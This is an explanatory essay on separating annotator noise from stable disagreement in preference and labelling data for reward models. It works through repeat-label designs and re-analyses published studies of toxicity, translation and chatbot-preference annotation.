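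| Always reversed | 80% | −0.64 |

In each row the first order is random, so coffee gets 60% of the labels. If the order stays the same when labels are repeated, a habit of clicking on the first answer looks like a firm taste, and the population looks like two camps. Always reversing the order produces a negative variance, which is impossible. Choosing a new random order each time makes the habit act like the coin toss that the theory assumes. The developer should also record the order each time, so that any tilt toward the first answer is visible.

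Repeat pairs can't show how many of the people who waver don't care, so the annotators also need a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues show that the share who choose it identifies α directly. Estimating α takes a much smaller sample than estimating τ, and 184 labels on a question are enough to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence. If 40% of annotators choose the option on the coffee question, the indifferent population in the earlier table becomes a good explanation for the flips. If nobody does, the camps or the bell curve are more plausible. Some people hardly ever use such an option, so the share who choose it probably underestimates indifference.

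The "no preference" option should appear in both rounds. If 40% of people choose it each time, they may be the same people, in which case 40% choose it twice. Or everyone may be undecided 40% of the time, in which case only 16% choose it twice. With this option available, simply comparing disagreement and flip rates no longer works, so the developer should code "no preference" as 0 and calculate τ as a covariance. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare them" are also useful, since a single button records only the total of the two.

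A developer with a dataset of 10,000 questions, each labeled once, could draw 540 at random, have the original annotator label each one again after a few weeks, and have a second annotator label each one once. This adds 1,080 labels, an increase of only about 11%. If the second annotator also repeats her labels, the number of added labels rises to 1,620, and the developer can estimate how much τ varies between questions as well as its average. Offering a "no preference" option adds no labels, but the developer may want to offer it only on this subset so that the other labels remain comparable with earlier data.

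## What have repeated labels shown about real annotators?

People who judge the same thing twice often contradict themselves, but how often depends heavily on the task. The rate was fairly low in the laboratory choices between gambles described earlier. In the first experiment of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, participants picked the same lottery on all four showings in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, three of the six possible pairs of showings disagreed if the choices split three to one, and four disagreed if they split two to two. The flip rate was therefore between 9.5% and 12.7%.

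Agranov and Ortoleva's 90% and Adamo and Coricelli's 84% sound much higher, but they are the shares of people who changed their answer to at least one question. Even someone who rarely flips will do so at least once if they answer enough questions. If people flip on 10% of repeat pairs and each answers 20 questions twice, 88% will flip at least once. Only the rate per repeat pair can be compared with the between-person disagreement rate.

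### Choices between a chatbot's answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember things about their users, is the closest real counterpart to asking about coffee and tea twice. Participants recruited online compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. For each query, a language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person's life and past requests and one without. Participants chose on a five-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

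Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Comparisons | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 34 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 51 | 68.0% |

People failed to repeat their preference in 24 comparisons (32%), but they may have switched to the other answer less often than that. The 32% also includes cases where someone first preferred one answer and then called the two "about the same." Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main study, so a fair number of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

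Stronger preferences were more consistent, as Thurstone's model predicts, but the samples were small. The difference between 58.6% and 73.9% has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points either way, so it could be zero. The margin on the overall 68% is about 11 points, and probably more, because each person contributed several comparisons.

The researchers responded by dropping the slight preferences and fitting their reward model to 291 clear ones. It predicted 72.8% of these correctly, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own clear preferences. The limit set by human inconsistency may be higher than that repeat rate, though. If each person has a stable preference and sometimes slips, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies slips on about 15% of labels, because either label in a pair can be a slip. A model that knew everyone's stable preferences would then match about 85% of the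 labels.

The study doesn't measure disagreement between people, because each participant judged answers to her own queries, written with her own memories. A between-person rate from another project can't be used instead, because disagreement rates depend on how close the answers are, and the projects used different answers. Subtracting 32% from the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers leaves 5 points, or a τ of 0.10, but subtracting it from the 27% disagreement among OpenAI's screened labelers leaves about −5 points, which is impossible. The memory study also selected its pairs unusually, keeping the 15 out of 100 candidates for each person in which the notes made the most substantial difference.

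### The same person on different questions

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked people to repeat labels on four language-processing tasks and found inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. A 2023 version of the paper argues that such inconsistency undermines researchers' often unstated assumption that labels vary only because annotators differ from one another.

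Such an average can hide large differences between questions, even for a single person. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who read three Sumerian myths in English translation, divided each into episodes and gave every episode one of seven functions, such as contact, exchange or disruption. The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Shvets measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where episodes began, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for their functions.

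The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned the same function one step earlier or later than before, a pattern we would miss if we treated each change as an independent slip. Shvets proposes using the gap between stable boundaries and unstable labels to detect annotations that a language model has secretly produced, but one reader is weak evidence for that. The result does show that a flip rate depends on the question as well as the person answering it.

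### When both rates are available

Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, compared annotators' ratings with their own earlier ratings and with those of other annotators. Annotators saw a video frame and an event, such as a wedding or a medical procedure, and rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that the frame came from a video of that event. Five months later, the researchers invited the six most active annotators back, and five accepted and each rated 60 of the same images again.

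The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same images, averaged 0.788 between a person's two sets and 0.673 between different people. The researchers conclude that some of the variation between annotators comes from individuals' own inconsistency, and that the rest has other causes, such as background knowledge or where people look.

The gap between the correlations can be used like the covariance identity for choices, to separate lasting differences between people from noise. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part everyone shares, a lasting personal part and momentary noise. Ratings from different people have only the shared part in common, which accounts for 67.3% of the variance. A person's two ratings also have the lasting part in common, which adds 11.5 points. The remaining 21.2% is noise. Of the variance that people don't share, about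 35% is therefore lasting and 65% is noise.

This is only a rough estimate, because Spearman correlations measure order and not variance. Also, everybody contributed to the between-person correlation, but the within-person correlation describes only five prolific annotators, who may have been more careful than the rest. If they were, the lasting share is smaller than 35%. The estimate is also based on judgments of how likely an image is to show a wedding, and people presumably differ less in taste there than they do about drinks.

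Translation researchers have been collecting preferences for longer. From 2008 until 2017, the main annual machine translation competition, WMT, used people's rankings of competing translations as its official measure. It then moved to scores from 0 to 100. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation before giving it such a score. The same annotators annotated an identical set of English-to-German documents again two months later, and another group scored the documents independently.

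People agreed less with themselves than with the other group. Under the new method, scores correlated at 0.403 within a person and 0.482 between people. Under MQM, an established method in which specialists also classify each error, the correlations were 0.189 and 0.281.

The comparisons were probably not made under the same conditions, since these results taken literally would mean a negative amount of lasting disagreement. The between-person comparison for the new method compared bilingual annotators with professional translators, who marked more than twice as many errors per passage. For MQM, it used an earlier campaign with different software and a different order of documents, in which annotators marked about 3.4 errors per passage, compared with about 0.5 in the new one. Annotators may also have been less careful the second time, which would lower only the within-person correlation.

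MQM also gives the opposite answer when the measure changes. A person who marked an error in a passage marked one there again 61.9% of the time, while annotators from the two campaigns matched in this way only 40.1% of the time. The gap suggests strong lasting disagreement, though much of it could arise because annotators in the earlier campaign marked far more errors. Comparing the two rates is informative only if the people, instructions and software are alike in both comparisons.

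*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is closer to preference labels because its annotators judged pairs of language model responses, rating how similar they were on a five-point scale. Some pairs came back after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, and the study reports high consistency within each person. Agreement between people was much lower for some questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that people have lasting differences about what counts as the same meaning, although it does not show that they would prefer different answers.

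### The Disagreement Deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is the most complete attempt to remove noise from real labels. It deals with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Developers usually test a classifier against the majority label for each item, which ignores everyone in the minority. Testing it against every individual label would penalize it for annotators' slips. Gordon and colleagues want to count only each annotator's "primary label", the one she would give most often if she labeled the item attentively many times with no memory of her earlier answers.

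They first estimate how often a label differs from the annotator's primary label. If p is the chance of such a slip, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p), as in the true-and-error model described earlier. They group items by how the labels split, assuming that people waver more on contested items, and calculate one slip rate per group, because very few datasets have enough repeats to calculate p for each annotator on each item.

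The main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit assembled, with labels from 4 to 10 annotators per comment and about 100,000 repeat labels. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators placed in the same category, the flip rate was 29.1%. Solving the equation gives p = 17.6%.

They then correct the split. If a share s of labels says "toxic" and slips are equally likely in both directions, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

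(s − p)/(1 − 2p).

For a 60–40 split this gives (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352) = 65%, so the estimated split in stable opinion is 65–35. The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% "non-primary", which doesn't follow from the formula. The discrepancy makes little difference, because the procedure then discards the 18% and the rest divides about 66–34. If a minority is smaller than the slip rate, the method sets its share to zero and treats the item as unanimous.

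The calculation from the coffee example applies here because this is also a real 60–40 split with a flip rate. Two different people disagree on 48% of such comments and one person flips on 29.1%, so τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.291) = 0.38. About 39% of the variance in the labels comes from lasting differences between people and 61% from inconsistency. Neither the view that disagreement is mostly noise nor the view that it is mostly diversity of opinion fits these figures well.

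The figure is approximate. With 10 or fewer labels per comment, a 6–4 split among annotators may reflect a 75–25 or 50–50 split in the public. Repeated items in crowdsourced data also often serve as attention checks, and people who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are. The correction to 65–35 assumes two camps that make mistakes at the same rate. That assumption matters little here, because a bell curve of opinions with the same flip rate puts 63% of people on the side of calling the comment toxic.

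### Why the toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.73

After correcting the split for each comment, Gordon and colleagues draw ten or more labels from it and test the classifier against all of them. They report the result as ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic item above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

The best published model for Jigsaw's data scores 0.95 against majority labels. The 0.73 comes from the oracle, an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. The oracle scores 1 against majority labels by construction, but only 0.734 against the corrected ones. The 0.95 and the 0.73 are therefore scores for different systems. However, the score of a real model that the researchers trained fell by a similar amount, from 0.973 to 0.726.

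The oracle loses points because it assigns each comment one label, while people's stable opinions differ. Most of the loss comes from missed "toxic" labels. When the oracle labels a comment toxic, 77.4% of the corrected labels agree. But it finds only 49.4% of the corrected "toxic" labels, and the rest belong to people who consider a comment toxic when most others do not. For example, if ten people judge each of ten comments and one person in each group consistently considers the comment toxic, a classifier that follows the majority misses all ten toxic judgments.

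Removing the estimated noise recovered only a little of the loss. Against every individual label, slips included, the oracle scores 0.697.

| Task | Measure | Source of the slip rate | Oracle against every label | Oracle against estimated stable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | Repeat labels | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | Repeat labels | 79.1% | 79.5% |
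| Credibility of climate articles | Accuracy | Patterns across annotators | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Which sense of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | Patterns across annotators | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | Patterns across annotators | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that majority labels are good enough for tasks such as recognizing word senses and objects, but hide a lot of real disagreement about toxicity and credibility. Adult content is the clearest case of lasting disagreement. The average slip rate there is only 5.4%, so removing slips raises the score by less than half a point. The remaining errors come from people who consistently apply different standards.

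Only the toxicity and adult-content datasets had repeat labels. For the other three, the researchers predicted each annotator's label from those of similar annotators and treated the prediction errors as slips. On the adult-content data, this method gave a slip rate of 22.6%, four times the rate from repeats. An opinion that one annotator firmly holds but similar annotators don't share is hard to predict, so the method counts it as a slip. The credibility dataset's slip rate of 30.2% was estimated this way from only 50 articles and 26 annotators, so it deserves less trust than the toxicity result.

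The researchers checked their method on 577 comments for which at least one annotator had given three or more labels. They took each such annotator's most frequent answer as the primary label. The average slip rate was 10.1%, close to their grouped estimate of 11.2%. Correcting single labels on these comments brought the oracle's accuracy 27.4% closer to the value calculated from the primary labels, and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer, so most of the gap remained.

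Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. That is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, which rewards ranking. Suppose nobody considers one comment toxic and 40% of people consider another toxic. The oracle labels both non-toxic, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. A classifier that reported the shares, 0% and 40%, would score about 0.81 against the same opinions. So 0.73 is a reasonable estimate of the highest score for a system that must either remove a comment or leave it, but a system that can report how divided people are could score higher.

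The limit restricts a chatbot less than it does a platform that must make one decision about each comment, because a chatbot can give different users different answers.

Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gives no credit for an answer the annotator would sometimes choose. Someone who would call a comment toxic 55% of the time counts the same as someone who always would. This is a serious simplification for preference labels. A user who leans slightly towards coffee would be almost as happy with tea, but the corrected 65–35 split counts her the same as someone who always chooses coffee.

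### Variance components

Chew and colleagues divide disagreement among several sources at once, using the 500 reasoning problems and four annotators described earlier. Each problem asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second round, the annotators saw the labels and written explanations from all four, without knowing who had written them, and said whether each label made sense.

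When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied mainly across problems. On the logistic scale of their model, the standard deviation was 0.74 across problems, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 between rounds. Ambiguous problems had about nine times the odds of an error, but some of that association is built in because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the pattern of labels.

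When only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves counted as errors, the pattern reversed, with a standard deviation of 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across problems. The typical annotator rejected about 7% of her own labels, but given this spread, a strict one would reject about 21% and a lenient one about 2%. These rates are well below the 25% in *Consistency is Key*, but accepting a label that comes with a sensible explanation is easier than choosing the same label again from scratch.

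In the third analysis, each of the four judged everybody's labels.

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepts a label | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 | 21% |
| The problem | 0.94 | 17% |
| Particular pairs of labeler and judge | 0.23 | 4% |
| Whose label it is | 0.02 | Under 1% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 58% |

Chew and colleagues report the first four variances. The last row is π²/3, the variance a logistic model always assigns to a single yes-or-no response, and the shares follow from these variances. Well over half the variation is therefore unexplained. As before, one verdict per label isn't enough to separate momentary variation from a judge's lasting view of a particular problem.

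The researchers conclude that annotators differ in stable, systematic ways and that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared truth. The evidence looks more mixed. Their test for individual truths requires the labeler and labeler–judge variances to be much larger than the variance between problems, but here they are much smaller. The support for their conclusion comes from differences in judges' strictness, which is how readily they say yes, not their view of what follows from a particular sentence. The researchers also caution that shared habits, training or expertise could make two annotators agree consistently. With only four annotators, the estimated spread between people is also uncertain.

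### Causes inferred without asking again

The studies above have repeats, but mostly for judgments other than preferences. The best-known analysis of why people's preferences between model answers diverge has no repeats. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

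They developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, often finding several causes for one pair, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
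| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A typical example is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model answered it in 356 words and another in 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that more than 75% of cases involve factors such as length, complexity or unclear prompts.

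Their classification shows what people disagreed about, but not whether each person would take the same side again. If two annotators prefer the 356-word answer and two prefer the shorter one, they may have lasting tastes for detail or brevity. It is equally possible that all four see merit in both and would choose differently tomorrow. Length would be the cause of the disagreement either way. Most pairs of model answers also differ in length or format, including pairs on which annotators agree. To show that a difference in length divides people, one would have to compare how often it occurs in diverging pairs and in pairs on which they agree.

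The last row of the table covers factual mistakes and broken output in the answers, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. It is easy to misread as a count of annotators' own slips. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* claims that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but that claim may rest on this row, which can't support it. Overlooking a mistake in an answer is a kind of annotator error, but none of the ten rows would show when an annotator carelessly picked the answer she liked less.

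The strongest evidence for stable disagreement in these datasets is that annotators on both sides sometimes call their preferred answer significantly better. This happened on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Annotators with strong preferences are presumably less likely to change sides than those with slight ones. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences after only three days, so some of these disagreements may also be unstable.

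### What is missing for preference labels

*Consistency is Key* found that researchers in natural language processing often report agreement between annotators but rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves. Preference data shows the same imbalance. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have labels from several people per pair but no repeat labels from the same person, while the memory study has repeat labels but only one person per pair.

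None of these studies therefore gives τ for a choice between two answers from a chatbot. The toxicity data suggests that neither source of a 60–40 split is negligible, but drinks, poems and explanations of quantum mechanics may not divide people in the same proportions as insults do. The studies also don't compare flip rates across kinds of prompt, and a developer would need that comparison to personalize answers about taste while giving everyone the same proof. The delays between repeated labels range from three days to ten months on different tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the variation in consistency comes from the task and how much from the delay.

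Filling the main gap would take little new data. If the average pair in MultiPref resembled the coffee example, researchers could estimate the average τ to within 0.1 by choosing a little over 300 pairs at random and asking one of each pair's four annotators to judge it again.

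## When does asking twice mislead?

The repeat test of Saravanan and colleagues assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws with the same probabilities. This assumption can fail if annotators remember their first answer, or if their tastes or circumstances change before the second. These two failures bias the estimate of τ in opposite directions. Even when the assumption holds, τ may include lasting differences that have little to do with taste.

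### Remembering the first answer

An annotator who remembers choosing coffee may choose it again to save effort or to seem consistent. Suppose a share r of annotators repeat their first answer from memory and the rest judge the pair afresh. The flip rate shrinks to 1 − r of its true value, and the estimate becomes

estimated τ = (1 − r) · τ + r · (1 − μ²).

When people remember their first answers and repeat them, noise looks like stable disagreement. The more people do this, the closer the estimate of stable disagreement gets to its maximum, which is 0.96 for a 60–40 split.

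| Share who copy their first answer | Estimated τ if the split is pure noise | True τ if 20% of annotators flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.16 |

If 58% copied, a flip rate of 20% would be compatible with pure noise.

Survey researchers face the same problem. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier, and 60% did so correctly. The researchers attribute 17% of those successes to memory, or about one respondent in ten. The others who succeeded may have given the same answer again without remembering it, as people with a settled opinion would. The memory effect did not weaken as the interval within the survey grew, and a task meant to disrupt memory made no difference.

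If one annotator in ten copied their earlier answer, the error in τ would be at most 0.1. But annotators who remember an answer may not repeat it, and one pair among hundreds is probably harder to remember than a survey question about oneself. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) warn that people influenced by their earlier answers look too consistent, so researchers overestimate reliability and underestimate change. Occasionally, memory could make annotators look less consistent, if someone who remembers choosing coffee picks tea to hedge, much as some students hedged in the lottery experiments.

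### Changes between the two occasions

Suppose the hundred annotators all have firm preferences, so τ is 0.96. Over the next six months, six coffee drinkers switch to tea and six tea drinkers switch to coffee. The split is still 60–40, but because 12% of people have switched, the estimate falls to 2 × (0.48 − 0.12) = 0.72, which makes real disagreement look partly like noise.

Whether 0.72 is wrong depends on what it is used for. People disagreed equally firmly on both dates, but a developer who stored everyone's first choice would be serving 12% of them the wrong drink after six months. The repeat test measures the disagreement that lasts as long as the delay between the two askings, so that delay should roughly match how long the developer plans to rely on a stored preference.

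Temporary circumstances are harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of people always choose coffee, 40% always choose tea, and 20% want coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. If everyone labels the pair in the morning, the split is 60–40. If they repeat it on another morning, nobody flips and τ is 0.96. If they repeat it in the evening, 20% flip, the split reverses to 40–60, and the covariance between the rounds gives τ = 0.64. Nobody's tastes are noisy in either case, and the best model would take the time of day into account.

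Here all the flips go from coffee to tea, which would alert a careful developer. Moods that vary from person to person produce flips in both directions, as noise does, so the developer would not notice them this way. Treating these flips as noise does little harm if the developer has no way to know a user's mood.

What an annotator has just read can also affect her choice. *Measurement*, a National Academies chapter on how people answer questions about themselves, explains that earlier questions can bring to mind considerations that people would otherwise not use. Researchers put unrelated "buffer" questions in between to weaken the effect. An annotator who has just compared answers about insomnia might lean toward tea. If the surrounding pairs change between rounds, this influence adds flips and lowers τ. If each annotator sees her batch again in the same order, the influence acts both times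 and looks like a lasting taste, which raises τ. Shuffling the batch is safer.

Because memory fades and tastes drift, a developer can learn something by repeating the question after both a short and a long delay. Suppose 15% of annotators flip after a day and 22% after two months, giving estimates of τ of 0.66 and 0.52. If memory is the main problem at the short delay and drift at the long one, the true value lies between these estimates. A developer who would make the same decision at either estimate doesn't need to know which is closer.

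### Answers that are not preferences

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioral research to question whether a label records a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost uncorrelated. Other studies found that people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues take four kinds of response from this research.

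| Kind of response | What it is | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers because the task requires it | Answers to the identical question vary widely | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person assembles a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording | Ask in a better way, and interpret with caution |
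| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects a failure of the task, such as careless reading or a confusing scale | Illogical answers in clear cases, or groups that read a criterion differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, though it may not be fully formed | Answers are stable over time and across wordings | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

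They propose four consistency checks. The temporal check compares answers to the same item at different times, as a repeat pair does. The framing check compares answers to items that have the same meaning but different wording. The order check compares answers when the options are reordered, and the cross-item check looks for a coherent position across different questions about the same value.

The framing check can detect effects of wording that an exact repeat misses. Suppose 60 of the hundred annotators choose coffee, but 30 of them do so only because the answer calls it "a classic pick-me-up". If they see the same text again, nobody changes their choice and τ is 0.96. If the second version says "a source of caffeine" and those 30 switch to tea, the covariance between the rounds is only 0.48. The lower figure is more useful for personalization, because a trained model will phrase its suggestions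 in its own way. So when preferences depend on wording, exact repeats overstate the disagreement that a developer can act on.

The temporal check has a different weakness. In their formal account, Ghafouri and colleagues expect a person with a genuine preference to give the same answer almost every time, and suggest that annotators who repeat themselves only about half the time are probably producing non-attitudes. But someone who mildly prefers coffee and chooses it 60% of the time gives the same answer twice on just 52% of occasions. This standard would treat a group of such people as having no real preference, even though the majority of a hundred of their labels would nearly always favor coffee. Inconsistency is therefore a poor reason to discard someone's labels, though it is a good reason not to personalize from them.

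### Steady answers to a different question

A person can also answer consistently every time but interpret the question differently from how the developer intended. Suppose the instructions say "choose the more helpful answer". Forty annotators take "helpful" to mean "better for your health" and choose tea, although they would rather drink coffee. They give the same answer each time, so τ is 0.96, which seems to strongly support personalization. But a model personalized from these labels would give them tea when they want coffee.

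The same question can measure different things in different people, which Ghafouri and colleagues call measurement non-invariance. To one annotator "helpful" may mean informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third easy to act on. They acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect this, and recommend comparing how groups respond to particular items and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. A simpler test is to reword the instructions for a random half of the annotators. If asking "which would you rather receive?" moves many people from tea to coffee, the original disagreement was about the instructions.

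*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to treat disagreement among annotators, describes several such cases. Some image annotators disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". In another experiment, people were more willing to say that an outfit matched a description than that it broke a dress code that used the same description. Over two-thirds of surveyed crowdworkers thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them with confusing items.

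Some differences in interpretation reflect values rather than mistakes. For example, someone who thinks a helpful answer should be comforting may have understood the instructions. Rewording the instructions shows how much the labels depend on the wording, but a developer still has to decide which interpretation to follow.

### What the PRISM scores show

PRISM's participants scored a model's answers on a 100-point scale. To look for inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases in which one participant had scored nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). They then kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same, and sorted them by hand into the four kinds.

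| Kind of response | Cases | Share | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | An answer that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | An answer that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

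The 57% is a share of cases selected because their scores were at least 15 points apart, so it isn't the share of all labels that reflect no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues note that this selection prevents them from estimating how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 comparisons they started with, but that isn't a proper rate either, since some comparisons weren't exact repeats and a person with no opinion might give 50 every time.

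They also sorted cases partly by content. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a plausible preference about it, and greetings are the clearest example. They put all 18 cases with generic content in this category. That result mostly follows from how they defined the categories, though they regard it as evidence that the categories capture real distinctions.

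An appendix to the same paper gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with 55% of 43,933 similar pairs at least 15 points apart. The rate hardly changes when the required similarity goes from 0.60 to 1.00, which is odd if the differences arise because people react inconsistently to the same material. The similarity score compares prompts, so many of these pairs may be different answers to one prompt, which people can reasonably score differently.

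Score changes are also a poor guide to changes in preference. An annotator who gives coffee 80 and tea 70 on Monday, then 60 and 50 on Friday, has moved both scores by 20 points without changing her preference. If she gives them 71 and 70, then 70 and 71, she has reversed her preference by moving each score one point. The greeting that was scored 10, 50 and 100 shows that one person's use of a scale can be very unstable, but not how often people reverse a choice between two answers.

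### What the PluriHarms scores show

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged the two prompts in three of these pairs to be equivalent in meaning. For the other four pairs, they decided in advance which prompt people should find more harmful.

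| Equivalent pair | Average harm rating, first prompt | Average harm rating, second prompt | Annotators whose ratings differ by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. In the other four pairs, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of responses.

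The reactor result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. The second prompt mentions maximizing power output, and annotators rated it about 15 points less harmful on average, which suggests that the wording changed what many of them thought the request meant. The app pair is better evidence because its two averages almost match, even though more than a fifth of annotators rated the two prompts very differently.

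Even there, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from wording, because some annotators would probably have moved their ratings by 30 points if they had seen the identical prompt twice. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to repeat prompts exactly and count how many more ratings change when the prompts are reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded prompts, in which about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, but only 15 people took part.

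### Who remains after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the annotators who contradict themselves most would change the results. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure, the less consistent half rated content 13.19 points less harmful on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm ratings had a correlation of −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency leans toward permissive judgments rather than being symmetric noise.

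Their measure compares ratings of different prompts rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. It sorts prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, takes the variance of one person's ratings within a theme, and divides it by the variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 is meant to indicate weak or absent preferences. But suppose an annotator sees ten prompts about self-harm and rates the four dangerous ones 100 and the six innocent ones 0. If her ratings on other themes divide in the same way, her ratio is slightly above 1, even if she would give exactly the same ratings next month.

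Someone who rates everything about self-harm 100 and everything about personal finance 10 has a ratio close to zero, so the measure at least partly rewards judging by topic. People who judge this way may also give high ratings to harmless questions about serious subjects, which could explain some of the 13-point gap without any permissive noise.

The paper also reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority view on whether its harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The total of 28 is almost exactly 18.6% of the roughly 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the reported figure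 probably combines both filters. Dropping the less consistent half alone changes about 11% of verdicts.

Some of those changes may also be due to chance. On a prompt that 60% of annotators consider harmful, a panel of five reaches that verdict only 68% of the time. Repeated draws should reduce this problem, but a fair test would compare those changes with the number that occur when a developer drops a random half of the annotators.

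The concern remains, and it also applies to a repeat test on drinks. In the earlier population, 46.7% of people always choose coffee, and the other 53.3% choose tea three times out of four. Only people in the tea camp ever flip. If the developer drops the flippers, the tea camp falls to 41.7% of the remaining annotators, and coffee's share of the labels rises from 60% to 62.5%. Firm coffee drinkers are then the majority of the annotators, even though most of the original population leans toward tea.

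Giving firm preferences more weight may be justified, but it is a decision about whose views count, and a developer who does it with a quality filter may not notice making that decision. Demographic screening wouldn't reveal the problem, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and similar traits explain almost none of the differences in their inconsistency measure. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting by inconsistency improves a reward model.

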